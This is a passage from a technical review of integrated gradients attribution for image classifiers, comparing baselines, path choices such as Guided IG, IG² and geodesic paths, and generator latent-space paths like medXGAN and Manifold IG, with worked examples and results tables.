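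The reply is that the baseline must shift with the data. Let $m$ be the image added to every input, so that the second network computes $f_2(u) = f_1(u - m)$. If the baseline becomes $x' + m$ when the input becomes $x + m$, the difference between them stays the same. The second network also has the same gradient at each point on its line as the first network has at the corresponding point. Therefore

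$$\mathrm{IG}_i(f_2;\ x + m,\ x' + m) = \mathrm{IG}_i(f_1;\ x,\ x')$$

for every $m$, including the cat. This is a case of affine scale invariance, like the switch from Fahrenheit to Celsius.

Tan makes the same reply for uniform shifts and confirms it on digits. But for a cross-shaped shift, Tan reports that the attributions change even when the baseline shifts too, which contradicts the equation. Tan's explanation considers only uniform baselines, but the matching baseline after a cross-shaped shift is not uniform. If the attributions did change, something else in the experiment must have differed, such as a first layer that didn't cancel the shift exactly.

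The criticism is still a good warning against choosing a baseline by its numeric values without checking what image they represent. Many image pipelines subtract the average colour of the training data before passing an image to the classifier, so an input of all zeros represents a dull uniform colour instead of black. An edited copy avoids this problem because it goes through the same preprocessing as the original.

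### Expected gradients

Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, use the whole training set as the baseline. Their method, expected gradients, gives feature $i$

$$\mathrm{EG}_i = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\ \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)\right].$$

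$D$ is the distribution of the training data. To estimate the average, one repeatedly draws a training example $x'$ and a random position $\alpha$ on the line from that example to the input, and computes the gradient there. A black pixel can now get credit because many training images are brighter at that spot. The attributions add up to the input's score minus the average score of the training examples, which generally differs from the score of their average image. Sturmfels and colleagues note that with the same number of gradients, this sum is less accurate than IG's, because the samples have to cover many baselines as well as positions.

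Erion and colleagues compared expected gradients with IG on 18 measures that keep or remove features in order of attribution, and expected gradients did better on 17. If the measures were independent coin tosses, a result at least that good would occur about 7 times in 100,000, but they are variants of one another on the same synthetic data, so they are not independent. The margins were also small, for example 3.73 against 3.67 on a measure where random attributions scored 0.03.

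One can also choose a set of baselines to fit the question. *FRInGe* (2026) cites work in particle physics that averages over background events, so the attributions describe how one event differs from the background. *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients* (2025) combines baselines such as black, white and noise, giving more weight to those with a higher fitness score.

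### Do tests favour one baseline?

Sturmfels and colleagues ran deletion tests on 1,000 photographs that the classifier labelled correctly. They replaced the highest-ranked pixels with either an average value or blurred versions of themselves. Training examples and uniform noise worked better as baselines than most of the alternatives. The blurred baseline did equally well when the test also removed pixels by blurring them, which suggests that deletion scores partly depend on whether the baseline and the test represent missing pixels in the same way. Sturmfels and colleagues do not name a best baseline.

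A newer comparison, *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026), also finds that the ranking of baselines depends on the path. It tested three baselines on 500 ImageNet photographs with the ResNet18 network. It scored them with DiffID, which is based on inserting and deleting pixels in order of attribution, and where higher is better. Guided IG and Spectral IG replace the straight line with other paths.

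| Method | Zeros | Average colour | Blurred copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided IG | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral IG | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

For IG, a blurred copy of the image as the baseline gets a DiffID score almost twice as high as zeros, while for Spectral IG, zeros score best of the three baselines. Such tests can help someone choose a baseline when they have no particular comparison in mind. But if they want to know why an edit changed the decision, they already have the second image to use as the baseline, and a higher DiffID for a blurred copy is no reason to replace it.

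### Features that the edit left unchanged

With an edited copy as the baseline, the blind spot covers every feature that the edit left alone. Take $f = x_1 x_2$, and let $x_1$ go from 0 to 1 while $x_2$ stays at 1. On the line between the two inputs, the slope for $x_1$ is always 1 and the slope for $x_2$ is $\alpha$. Hence

$$\mathrm{IG}_1 = (1 - 0)\int_0^1 1\,d\alpha = 1, \qquad \mathrm{IG}_2 = (1 - 1)\int_0^1 \alpha\,d\alpha = 0 .$$

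The second feature gets zero attribution, although the score could not have risen if $x_2$ had been 0. Any other monotone path would also give it zero, because $x_2$ has the same value in the baseline and the input. Its Shapley value is zero for the same reason. With the baseline $(0,0)$, IG gives each feature one half.

An attribution of zero for $x_2$ is correct if the question is which change raised the score from 0 to 1, but the score still depends on $x_2$. Suppose a classifier counts an upturned mouth as a smile only when the eyes are open. An edit that straightens the mouth and leaves the eyes open gives the eyes zero attribution, and a second edit that closes them is needed to show that they matter. Averaging over baselines can hide this distinction. With the baselines $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$, the attributions are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and their average, $(1/2,1/2)$, matches neither comparison.

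### Which score to explain

Suppose the original class's logit falls from 4 to 3 between the original and the edited copy, while the rival's rises from 1 to 5. The original class goes from leading by 3 to trailing by 2, a swing of 5. Attributions for the original class's logit alone cover only 1 point of that swing. The other 4 come from the rival's logit, and a feature that affected only the rival would get zero attribution.

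The difference between the two logits includes both effects, and its attributions add up to $1 - (-4) = 5$. It also leaves out changes that don't affect the decision. If an edit adds 2 to every logit, all the probabilities stay the same, but the attributions for any single logit still add up to 2.

With only two classes, the probability $p$ of the original class depends only on its logit lead over the other class, falling from about 0.95 at a lead of 3 to about 0.12 at a lead of −2. The gradient of $p$ contains the factor $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at a tie but 0.10 at a lead of −2 and 0.05 at a lead of 3. Explaining the probability therefore gives more weight to features that act near the decision boundary, while explaining the difference of logits counts a point of lead equally wherever it occurs. With more than two classes, the logits of uninvolved classes also affect the probability.

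Sundararajan and colleagues explained the probability of the highest-scoring class, which suits a comparison with a black image. When the question is why a classifier chose one class over another, the difference between their logits is usually a better score. The probability makes more sense when its value matters, as when a hospital acts on any predicted risk above 10%.

### Generating a baseline from a rival class

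Apples and oranges are both round, so a classifier's reason for choosing "apple" over "orange" should involve colour more than shape. Shih, Tien and Karnin (2020) argue in *GANMEX* that subtracting the two class scores does not reveal this when the baseline is black. For a photograph of an apple, the probability of "orange" is near zero and will probably stay there along the path to the black image. The attributions for "orange" are then also near zero, so subtracting them from those for "apple" changes almost nothing. This argument applies to probabilities but may not hold for logits, because the logit for "orange" can change a lot while its probability stays near zero.

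GANMEX therefore takes the baseline from the rival class $t$. Ideally it would be the image $\tilde{x}$ that minimises

$$\|x - \tilde{x}\| - \log R(\tilde{x}) - \log S_t(\tilde{x}),$$

where $R$ is the probability that an image is realistic and $S_t$ is the classifier's probability for the rival class. The first term keeps the baseline close to the input, the second keeps it realistic, and the third makes the classifier assign it to the rival class. Shih and colleagues train a generator to produce such an image in one step. A second network learns to tell its images from real ones, and the classifier under study, with its weights frozen, judges their class. Training took between 5 and 24 hours, after which each baseline took less than a tenth of a second.

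When the generator turned a handwritten 0 into a 6, it kept the left-hand curve, erased the top right corner and closed the lower loop. The obvious alternative baseline is the nearest training image of the rival class, but that image is often not very similar to the input. On photographs of house numbers, the average distance from the input was 5.9 for the nearest training image and 3.4 for the generated one. On plain handwritten digits, the two were equally close. When Shih and colleagues left out the distance term on coloured digits, the generator often changed the colour as well as the digit, although colour was unrelated to the labels.

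Their main test used pictures of a pizza or a stop sign pasted onto a bedroom or a bamboo forest, with each combination as its own class. When two classes share either the object or the scene, the attributions should fall on the part that differs. The table gives the average size of the attributions in the shared region divided by their average size in the region that differs, so lower is better. For expected gradients, they drew examples only from the rival class.

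| What differs | IG, zeros | IG, nearest training image | Expected gradients | IG, GANMEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| Scene | 2.44 | 1.25 | 1.07 | 1.03 |

GANMEX did best in both rows, but when only the scene should have differed, the object's pixels still got as much credit on average as the scene's. The generator must have altered the object too, because unchanged pixels get exactly zero credit. A perfect edit would therefore score 0 whatever the classifier relied on, so a low ratio partly reflects how precisely the generator edited the image.

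IG with GANMEX did less well on other measures. When Shih and colleagues inverted the 100 highest-ranked pixel values, it lowered the score most on handwritten digits and house numbers, but expected gradients did slightly better on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs. Expected gradients also beat IG with GANMEX on all three datasets in two tests that alter features one at a time. In one of these tests, on house numbers, expected gradients scored 0.55 and IG with GANMEX scored 0.27.

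They also replaced the classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, to test whether the attributions changed. With a baseline of zeros, IG's attributions still showed the digit's outline even for a randomised network. With GANMEX, the outline broke up. The blind spot partly explains this contrast, because a black background gets zero attribution whatever the weights are. Sundararajan and Taly (2018) had already made this point about an earlier randomisation test in *A Note about: Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*. Once they excluded the pixels that get zero because of the baseline and kept the signs of the others, IG's attributions for trained and random networks were uncorrelated.

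Another experiment gives better evidence for using the classifier to train the generator. Shih and colleagues trained a second generator with its own class predictor in place of the classifier. Its baselines looked similar, but when they randomized the classifier's weights, neither the baselines nor the attributions changed much, so the attributions were not specific to the classifier.

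## Choosing a better path through pixel space

Even with a well-chosen baseline, IG runs the classifier on images that a camera would not normally produce. The image halfway between the smiling face and its edited copy shows a smile and a straight mouth overlapping at half strength. With a black baseline, the images on the line are darkened versions of the photograph. Gradients can be erratic this far from the data manifold, and IG weights them the same as gradients near the real images.

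*Guided Integrated Gradients* describes how this can add noise even where the score is steady. Very close to an image on the line, there may be one image with a much higher score and another with a much lower score. The gradient is then large but nearly perpendicular to the line. In the paper's example, the score barely changes between $\alpha = 0.3$ and $\alpha = 1$, yet the gradient stays large. These gradients tend to be similar along the line, so they add up to attributions on irrelevant pixels instead of cancelling out.

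### Where on the line the attributions come from

Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, measured how much each part of the line contributes. They used 2,500 ImageNet photographs with a grey baseline, and split each line where the logit had completed 90% of its rise. For InceptionV3, this was at $\alpha \approx 0.28$ on average. By completeness, the attributions from the remaining, nearly flat stretch add up to only 10% of the rise. But in absolute values, the flat stretch contributed about 2.5 times as much as the steep one. Much of this came from positive and negative attributions that cancelled in the total but could still show up in the attribution map. For ResNet-50 and VGG-19, the ratio was about 1.8.

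Attributions from the flat stretch also ranked the pixels less well. Miglani and colleagues removed the highest-ranked pixels first, then repeated the test with the lowest-ranked first, and measured the area between the two score curves, where a larger area means a better ranking. For InceptionV3, the steep stretch alone scored 0.284, the flat stretch 0.157 and the whole line 0.249.

Unfamiliar images can't be the whole explanation, though, because the flat stretch is at the end nearest the real photograph, where the image is only slightly faded even at $\alpha = 0.8$. The measurements may also not apply to a face and its edited copy, where the score could change anywhere on the line. Miglani and colleagues recommend plotting the score along the line, which takes little computation and shows whether there is a long flat stretch.

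### Guided IG

Guided IG replaces the straight line with a path that puts off moving the most sensitive pixels:

1. Start at the baseline and compute the gradient of the score.
2. Among the pixels that have not yet reached their values in the input, pick the 10% with the smallest gradients, ignoring sign.
3. Move only those pixels towards their final values, and add each one's gradient times its movement to its attribution.
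4. Repeat from the new image until every pixel has its final value.

Pixels only move towards their final values, so the path is monotone. Unlike IG, the method can't compute the gradients for a single image in parallel, because each step depends on the previous one.

For example, Guided IG and IG give different attributions for $f = x_1 + x_1 x_2$ between the baseline $(0,0)$ and the input $(1,1)$. At the baseline, the slope is 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$, so Guided IG moves $x_2$ first. This doesn't change the score while $x_1$ is 0, so $x_2$ gets zero attribution. Then $x_1$ moves with a slope of 2 and gets the whole change of 2. IG gives 1.5 to $x_1$ and 0.5 to $x_2$.

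The path can stray far from the straight line. To limit this, the paper adds anchors, which are points on the line that the path has to pass through. The main test uses the attributions to guess which pixels belong to the object or lesion, and compares the guess with human annotations. A random guess would score about 0.5, and a perfect guess would score 1. All the path methods here use a black baseline.

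| Images | Edge detector | IG | Guided IG | Guided IG, 20 anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, Inception network | 0.610 | 0.655 | 0.712 | 0.696 |
| Open Images, ResNet | 0.606 | 0.557 | 0.630 | 0.624 |
| Retina scans | 0.643 | 0.833 | 0.619 | 0.863 |

Guided IG beats IG on both sets of everyday photographs. Without anchors, it does far worse than IG on the retina scans, which a network grades for a complication of diabetes. Adding anchors makes it slightly better than IG. An edge detector, which doesn't use the classifier, also beats IG on Open Images, so a good score on this test is weak evidence that a method finds the pixels a classifier relies on.

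Another test reveals the highest-ranked pixels first and measures how quickly the classifier's score recovers. Guided IG's gain on ImageNet with the Inception network is smaller in this test, at 0.516 against 0.499 for IG. On Open Images, Guided IG without anchors scores 0.634, below IG's 0.694, and needs 40 anchors to reach 0.734.

### IG²

Zhuo and Ge (2024), in *IG²*, build the path and the baseline together. They start from the input $x$ and choose a reference image $x^r$ from another class. Let $\phi$ be the activations in the network's second-to-last layer, which serve as its internal representation of an image. Each step changes the current image $u$ so that its representation moves closer to the reference's:

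$$u \leftarrow u - \eta\,\frac{g}{\|g\|}, \qquad g = \nabla_u \,\|\phi(u) - \phi(x^r)\| .$$

The number $\eta$ sets the step size. The successive images form the path, and the last one becomes the baseline. IG² then applies the path integral formula. Each pixel's change at each step is proportional to a gradient, so its attribution is a sum of products of two gradients, which explains the name. A pixel gets a large attribution only if it affects both the score and the distance to the reference's representation.

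Guided IG changes the least sensitive pixels first, while IG² mostly changes pixels that quickly alter the representation. Zhuo and Ge argue that IG²'s path therefore leaves the flat region sooner. On ImageNet with InceptionV3, IG² scored 0.805 for agreement with human annotations, compared with 0.536 for IG with a black baseline and 0.599 for Guided IG. On a deletion test, where lower is better, IG² scored 0.115 and IG scored 0.205.

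These comparisons change the path and the baseline at once. Zhuo and Ge separated the two on wafer maps, which show defects on silicon wafers:

| Path | Baseline | Agreement with annotations (higher is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Black | 0.732 | 0.829 | 0.061 |
| Straight line | From IG² | 0.845 | 0.842 | 0.041 |
| From IG² | From IG² | 0.849 | 0.898 | 0.036 |

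The baseline accounts for nearly all the improvement in agreement with the annotations and most of the improvement in deletion. The path matters more for insertion, which reveals the highest-ranked pixels first.

IG² is a poor fit for explaining an existing edit. If the edited face serves as the reference, the path moves toward that face's representation, but the final image may not look like the face itself. Zhuo and Ge say their baselines stay close to realistic data, but the procedure doesn't enforce this. As they acknowledge, it follows the method for making adversarial examples, without the usual limit on how far the image may change.

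### Geodesic paths

In *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, Salek and Enguehard (2025) look for a path that avoids regions where the score is steep. They measure a path's length by how much the score changes along it, so crossing steep regions makes a path longer, and they call the shortest path a geodesic.

This definition doesn't single out a path that avoids steep regions, because it measures length as the total of all the rises and falls in the score. Any path on which the score never reverses direction therefore has the smallest possible length, $|f(x) - f(x')|$, and the straight line is often such a path. In practice, Salek and Enguehard penalise the size of the gradient in every direction, which does favour flat regions. For problems with a few features, they sample points, link each to its nearest neighbours, and search for the path with the lowest total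 penalty. For images, they start from the straight line and use an optimiser to bend it away from large gradients without letting it stray too far.

The test of the image version used 100 photographs from Pascal VOC 2012 and a black baseline. It measured comprehensiveness, the average fall in the class probability after masking the highest-ranked pixels. Geodesic IG scored 0.27, IG 0.21 and a random ranking 0.16. The paper gives no confidence intervals for this small sample. Geodesic IG took about 14 minutes per image, roughly 840 times as long as IG.

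### What a classifier-dependent path gives up

All three methods keep completeness and the dummy property, which hold for any path. For IG², the attributions add up to the difference between the classifier's output at the input and its output at the baseline IG² constructs. The optimiser in geodesic IG can shift the endpoints slightly, so Salek and Enguehard add a penalty to hold them in place.

Guided IG generally doesn't satisfy linearity, because it can follow different paths for different scores. Suppose the logit for "smiling" is $x_1 + x_1x_2$ and the logit for "not smiling" is $-3x_2$, again between $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$. Guided IG gives $(2, 0)$ for the first and $(0, -3)$ for the second, so subtracting them gives $(2, 3)$. Applied directly to the difference $x_1 + 3x_2 + x_1x_2$, it moves $x_1$ first and gives $(1, 4)$. IG gives $(1.5, 3.5)$ either way.

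Anyone explaining a difference of logits with Guided IG should therefore build the path from that difference. Integrating both logits along the same path would also restore linearity. The theorems that single out IG don't settle whether such a path is worse, because Lundstrom and Razaviyayn define a path using only its two endpoints, not the classifier.

### Does avoiding steep regions remove noise or evidence?

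The argument that some pixel credit is noise rests on the flat stretch of the path that Miglani and colleagues measured. Large gradients there add credit to many pixels while the score barely changes, and leaving the stretch out improves the pixel ranking. A path that avoids steep regions still gives the same total credit.

But a path can preserve the total and still give a feature too little credit. In the example with $f = x_1 + x_1x_2$, the score would have reached only 1 if $x_2$ had stayed at 0. Guided IG gives $x_2$ no credit because it moves $x_2$ while $x_1$ is still 0, when changing $x_2$ has no effect on the score. IG and the Shapley value both assign 1.5 to $x_1$ and 0.5 to $x_2$. If a classifier responds to a smile more strongly when the eyes are narrowed, Guided IG could likewise move the eyes early and credit their contribution to the mouth.

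Salek and Enguehard propose an axiom under which the absolute values of the attributions add up to the absolute change in score, and they claim to prove that geodesic paths are exactly the ones that satisfy it. The function $f = x_1 - x_2$ is a counterexample. Between $(0,0)$ and $(2,1)$, every path gives attributions of 2 and −1, whose absolute values add up to 3, while the score changes by 1. The axiom would be undesirable even if a path could satisfy it, because it doesn't allow for evidence against the decision, where some features lower the score while others raise it. In the invented smile classifier, the eyes' contribution of −0.4 correctly described how the classifier behaved.

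Walker, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Integrated Decision Gradients*, take the opposite approach and give more weight to the stretch where the score changes fastest. They keep the straight line and multiply each gradient by the rate at which the score is changing there:

$$\mathrm{IDG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{df}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha .$$

On 5,000 ImageNet photographs with the ResNet-101 network, Walker and colleagues' method had a deletion score of 0.108, against 0.181 for IG and 0.155 for Guided IG (lower is better). It beat the other methods in all 12 of their comparisons. But it loses completeness, although they claim to keep it. The attributions add up to $\int (df/d\alpha)^2\,d\alpha$, which is 2 for the saturating function between 0 and 2, where completeness requires 1. Doubling the classifier's score also quadruples every attribution.

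Guided IG avoids pixels with large gradients, while Walker and colleagues emphasise positions along the line where the score changes. Both approaches can beat IG because a large gradient and a changing score are different kinds of steepness. A large gradient where the score is steady may well be noise. But Miglani and colleagues also found that the gradient spikes where the logit rises, so its size alone doesn't separate noise from evidence. For an edited face, it makes sense to compute both IG and Guided IG. Where they disagree, the attribution depends on the order in which the pixels change, and a cleaner-looking map isn't a reason to prefer either result.

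### Moving pixels separately leaves the data manifold

Guided IG can also produce unrealistic images, because each step changes some pixels and holds the rest still, whereas neighbouring pixels in real photographs change together. Turning a head slightly, for example, shifts whole edges and textures. *Manifold-Aligned Guided Integrated Gradients for Reliable Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) proves that such a step leaves the data manifold under certain conditions.

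They assume that the manifold is smooth and has a positive reach $\tau$, the distance within which every point has a single nearest point on the manifold. A manifold that bends sharply has a small reach. Consider a step $\Delta x$ from a point on the manifold, no longer than $\tau/2$, and let $\Delta x_\perp$ be the part of it perpendicular to the manifold. If

$$\|\Delta x_\perp\| > \frac{\|\Delta x\|^2}{\tau},$$

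the step ends off the manifold. The reason is that a point on the manifold at distance $d$ from the start can be at most $d^2/(2\tau)$ away from the flat surface that touches the manifold there. With a reach of 10 and a step of length 0.1, a perpendicular part of more than 0.001, or 1% of the step, is enough. Halving the step halves that percentage, so taking smaller steps doesn't help.

The proposition covers a single step that starts on the manifold. An edited face may be on the manifold, but a black square probably isn't. Kim and colleagues argue that Guided IG's steps generally have a large enough perpendicular part, but they don't prove it for real images. For a whole path, they give only an upper limit on the distance from the manifold, so the path may stay much closer. The inequality also applies to any step with a large perpendicular part, including a step along IG's straight line.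 Anchors therefore only keep Guided IG close to another path that can leave the manifold. Kim and colleagues instead change the entries of a generator's code, so that each step changes many pixels together.

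## Running the path through a generator's latent space

A generator can produce a path from the edited face to the original without the overlapping mouths of IG's cross-fade. Decoding the midpoint between the two faces' latent codes should give one face with half a smile.

The recipe has four steps:

1. Encode the baseline and the input to get their codes, $z' = E(x')$ and $z = E(x)$.
2. Choose a series of codes that leads from $z'$ to $z$, usually along a straight line.
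3. Decode each code into an image.
4. At each image, multiply every pixel's gradient by that pixel's change on the way to the next image, and add up the products.

If $z(t)$ is the code at moment $t$, the images $G(z(t))$ form the latent path, and the attribution of pixel $i$ is

$$A_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(G(z(t))\bigr)\,\frac{d}{dt}G_i\bigl(z(t)\bigr)\,dt .$$

This is ordinary path integral attribution with a different path. It still assigns attributions to pixels, and assigning them to the entries of the latent code is a separate method. The pixel attributions add up to the score of the last decoded image minus the score of the first.

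A straight line between codes usually becomes a curve in pixel space because the decoder is not linear. Individual pixel values may also rise and fall along the curve. For example, a head might tilt and straighten again between two portraits, covering and uncovering part of the background. A background pixel can then get attribution despite having the same value at both ends, as can happen on any path that isn't monotone.

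### Enhanced IG

In *Enhanced Integrated Gradients*, Jha, Aicher and colleagues (2020) applied the method to a network that predicts how cells splice RNA. When a cell assembles an RNA message, it can include or skip certain stretches, called exons. The network predicts which it will do from 1,357 features, such as binding sites and exon lengths. A baseline of zeros makes little sense here because no exon has length 0.

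The comparison covered four paths. Two were straight lines, one between the original feature lists and one between their latent codes. The other two moved from one training example to a similar one until they reached the input, with similarity measured either in the original space or in latent space. The path through neighbours in the original space stays near real data without needing a decoder.

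To compare the paths, Jha and colleagues sorted the features into 781 groups. They then compared random exons with exons that the brain splices differently, and counted the groups that got significantly larger attributions for the latter. IG with a baseline of zeros produced no such groups. The straight path in latent space produced 85, the neighbour path in latent space 24, and the neighbour path in the original space 488.

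With a better baseline, the choice of path made little difference. When Jha and colleagues used typical exons that cells always include as the baseline, the straight line in the original space yielded 621 groups, and the other paths yielded similar numbers. For this network, a realistic baseline provided most of the increase in groups that the curved paths had provided. Jha and colleagues acknowledge that a longer list of features isn't necessarily better, and networks trained on any list with more than about 70 to 100 groups predicted splicing about equally well.

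### A code split into anatomy and pathology

A straight line between two codes can change everything about an image at once. In *medXGAN*, Dravid, Schiffers and colleagues (2022) trained a generator of medical scans whose code has two parts, so that the path can change the disease without changing the patient's anatomy. The first part, $z_1$, is meant to describe anatomy, and the second, $z_2$, is meant to describe the signs of disease that the classifier responds to.

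During training, $z_2$ is all zeros for a healthy scan, and its entries are drawn at random from a normal distribution for a diseased one. Each anatomy therefore has one healthy version and many diseased ones. The generator is trained against a second network that learns to distinguish generated scans from real ones. The generator's loss also includes a penalty when the frozen classifier's output differs from the requested diagnosis.

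To explain a real scan that the classifier calls diseased, Dravid and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Search by gradient descent for codes $z_1$ and $z_2$ whose decoded image matches the scan pixel by pixel and gets the same output from the classifier.
2. Keep $z_1$ and set $z_2$ to zero. The decoded image is a healthy version of the same patient and becomes the baseline.
3. Decode $G(z_1, \alpha z_2)$ as $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, so that the disease appears gradually.

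Searches that started from different random codes ended at nearly the same code, with an average cosine similarity of 0.965 for brain scans and 0.994 for chest X-rays.

Training encourages the split between anatomy and disease but doesn't guarantee it. Training rewards realistic scans with the requested diagnosis, but no loss term penalises $z_2$ for altering the anatomy. In the published examples, however, the lungs and skeleton stay in place.

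The generated scans are also easier to classify than real ones. The brain tumour classifier was right on 85.2% of real scans but agreed with the requested diagnosis on 99.2% of generated ones. For the COVID-19 classifier, the figures were 75.0% and 93.7%. Dravid and colleagues take this as evidence that the generator has captured the features the classifiers respond to. It may also mean that the generator exaggerates those features, in which case the path shows clearer signs of disease than real patients have.

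### Why LIG does not add up

Dravid and colleagues call their attribution formula Latent Integrated Gradients, or LIG:

$$\mathrm{LIG}_i = \bigl[G_i(z_1, z_2) - G_i(z_1, 0)\bigr]\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(G(z_1, \alpha z_2)\bigr)\,d\alpha .$$

The LIG formula resembles the IG formula, with decoded images in place of the cross-fades. But IG can put the total pixel difference outside the integral only because every pixel changes at a constant rate along a straight path. On a curved path, a pixel may change mostly in one short stretch, and its gradient there should count for more, but LIG weights all stretches equally. Sobieski and Biecek also keep the pixel difference outside when they restate the formula as a finite sum, which they use to adapt LIG to classifiers that expose only their outputs.

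An example invented and worked out for this report shows how much this can matter. Let the generator turn a single number $z$ into three pixels, $G(z) = (z,\ z^2,\ z)$, let the score be $f = x_1 x_2$, and let $z$ go from 0 to 1. The images at the two ends are $(0,0,0)$ and $(1,1,1)$, so the score rises from 0 to 1.

The gradient is $(x_2,\ x_1,\ 0)$, which equals $(z^2,\ z,\ 0)$ on the latent path. The pixels move at speeds $1$, $2z$ and $1$. The path integral attributions are therefore

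$$A_1 = \int_0^1 z^2 \cdot 1\,dz = \tfrac13, \qquad A_2 = \int_0^1 z \cdot 2z\,dz = \tfrac23, \qquad A_3 = 0 .$$

LIG leaves out the speeds and multiplies by the total changes, which are all 1. The second pixel then gets $\int_0^1 z\,dz = 1/2$.

| Method | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG, straight line in pixel space | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| Path integral, latent path | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1 |
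| LIG, latent path | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0 | 5/6 |

LIG's attributions add up to only five sixths of the change in score. This is because the second pixel changes fastest near the end of the path, where its gradient is largest, and LIG does not give that part of the path extra weight.

LIG also depends on how quickly the code moves. If the code starts slowly and speeds up, so that $z = s^2$ as $s$ goes from 0 to 1, the same images appear in the same order and the path integral attributions stay at $(1/3,\ 2/3,\ 0)$. But LIG changes to $(1/5,\ 1/3,\ 0)$, which adds up to only 8/15. To fix this, software that already has the decoded images and their gradients only needs to multiply each gradient by the pixel's change to the next image before summing, as Enhanced IG does.

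LIG is exact when the score is a weighted sum of pixels, or when the decoded path is a straight line at constant speed. Neither condition is safe to assume for a deep classifier and a deep generator, but comparing the sum of the attributions with the change in score reveals most failures.

Dravid and colleagues compared LIG with IG on brain scans, using a black baseline for IG. On average, LIG gave a non-zero attribution to 0.21 ± 0.09 times as many pixels as IG did. They conclude that LIG locates the important features more finely. But LIG's baseline was a healthy version of the scan, and pixels that are the same in the diseased and healthy versions get zero whatever the classifier does. This could explain much of the reduction. The ratio also doesn't show whether the pixels LIG kept are the right ones.

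Their perturbation test evaluated the difference map between the diseased and healthy versions of a scan, not LIG. They replaced the pixels that stood out in the map with the scan's average brightness and measured how far the predicted probability of disease fell. They did the same with the regions marked by Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at a network's last convolutional layer to make a coarse heatmap. The probability fell by 0.97 for the difference map and 0.89 for Grad-CAM on brain scans, and by 0.91 and 0.83 on chest X-rays. These results support medXGAN's edits but don't show whether LIG ranks the pixels within an edit correctly.

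### Realistic images can still have misleading gradients

Moving the pixel steps inside the integral restores completeness, but it leaves a subtler problem. In the three-pixel example, the first and third pixels are equal in every image that the generator can produce. Adding $c(x_1 - x_3)$ to the score therefore changes nothing on any generated image, whatever the number $c$. But the gradient changes by $(c,\ 0,\ -c)$, and the path integral attributions become

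$$\left(\tfrac13 + c,\ \ \tfrac23,\ \ -c\right).$$

The attributions still add up to 1. With $c = 100$, the first pixel gets about 100.3 and the third gets −100, although the two classifiers agree on every realistic image.

The reason is that a pixel gradient has one part along the data manifold and one part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part adds nothing to the total attribution, because the path moves only along the manifold. It still affects each pixel's product of gradient and change, and these contributions cancel only in the sum over pixels. If all the training images are realistic, a classifier with $c = 100$ fits them exactly as well as one with $c = 0$. Keeping the path on the manifold therefore avoids unrealistic images, but a large perpendicular gradient can still affect the attributions of individual pixels.

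The value −100 correctly describes how the classifier would react if someone changed the third pixel alone, but it is misleading as an account of a realistic edit, because the first and third pixels always change together. Adding up the attributions of pixels that move together helps, since the first and third pixels jointly get 1/3 for every value of $c$. The slope of the score with respect to the code is also the same for every $c$, which is an argument for attributing to the code instead. *Graph-based Integrated Gradients for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2025) describes a third option, choosing the baseline so that the attributions line up with the directions of the manifold.

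### The shortest path on the manifold

A generator allows many routes between the same two codes. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2024), in *Manifold Integrated Gradients*, choose the one along which the decoded image changes least in total. Let $J_G$ be the table of derivatives of every pixel with respect to every entry of the code. The length of a route is then

$$L = \int_0^1 \bigl\| J_G(z(t))\,z'(t) \bigr\|\,dt ,$$

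and the shortest route is called a geodesic. Salek and Enguehard's geodesics depend on how steeply the classifier's score changes. These depend only on the generator.

To find one, Zaher and colleagues start with evenly spaced codes on a straight line, keep the two ends fixed, and adjust the codes in between by gradient descent to reduce

$$\frac{1}{2\,\delta t}\sum_k \bigl\| G(z_{k+1}) - G(z_k) \bigr\|^2 ,$$

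where $\delta t$ is the time between neighbouring codes. Squaring makes one large jump cost more than several small ones, so each adjustment pulls a decoded image towards the average of its two neighbours. The search stops after at most 300 rounds. The attribution formula is the full path integral, with each pixel's movement inside.

The geodesic avoids large jumps and detours. It is no closer to the generator's manifold than a straight line between codes, because both paths decode entirely into images that the generator can produce. Its length also doesn't penalise passing through regions far from the codes of real images, where a decoder may produce poor pictures. Zaher and colleagues state that their method satisfies sensitivity, but this doesn't follow from completeness, because decoded pixels can reverse direction.

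Their experiments used photographs of pets and flowers and a variational autoencoder, an encoder and decoder trained together to compress images and reconstruct them. They added all-black and all-white images to its training data so that it could reproduce these usual baselines. They measured infidelity, the squared error from using the attributions to predict how the score responds to a perturbation, so lower is better. On the pet photographs, Manifold IG had an infidelity of 1.86, compared with 7.65 for IG and 4.30 for IG averaged over noisy copies of the input. On the flowers, the values were 3.46, 15.26 and 9.81, in the same order.

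Manifold IG's attribution maps also changed less than IG's when an attacker altered an image imperceptibly to produce a false map. With the VGG-16 network on pets, the similarity between the maps before and after the attack was 0.87 for Manifold IG and 0.43 for IG, where 1 means identical. But the attack was designed for IG's straight-line path, and one designed for Manifold IG might change its maps more. Encoding and decoding an image also tends to remove small alterations, which would make attributions along any latent path more robust. Neither comparison includes the straight latent path, so the experiments don't show whether using the geodesic improved the results.

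### MA-GIG

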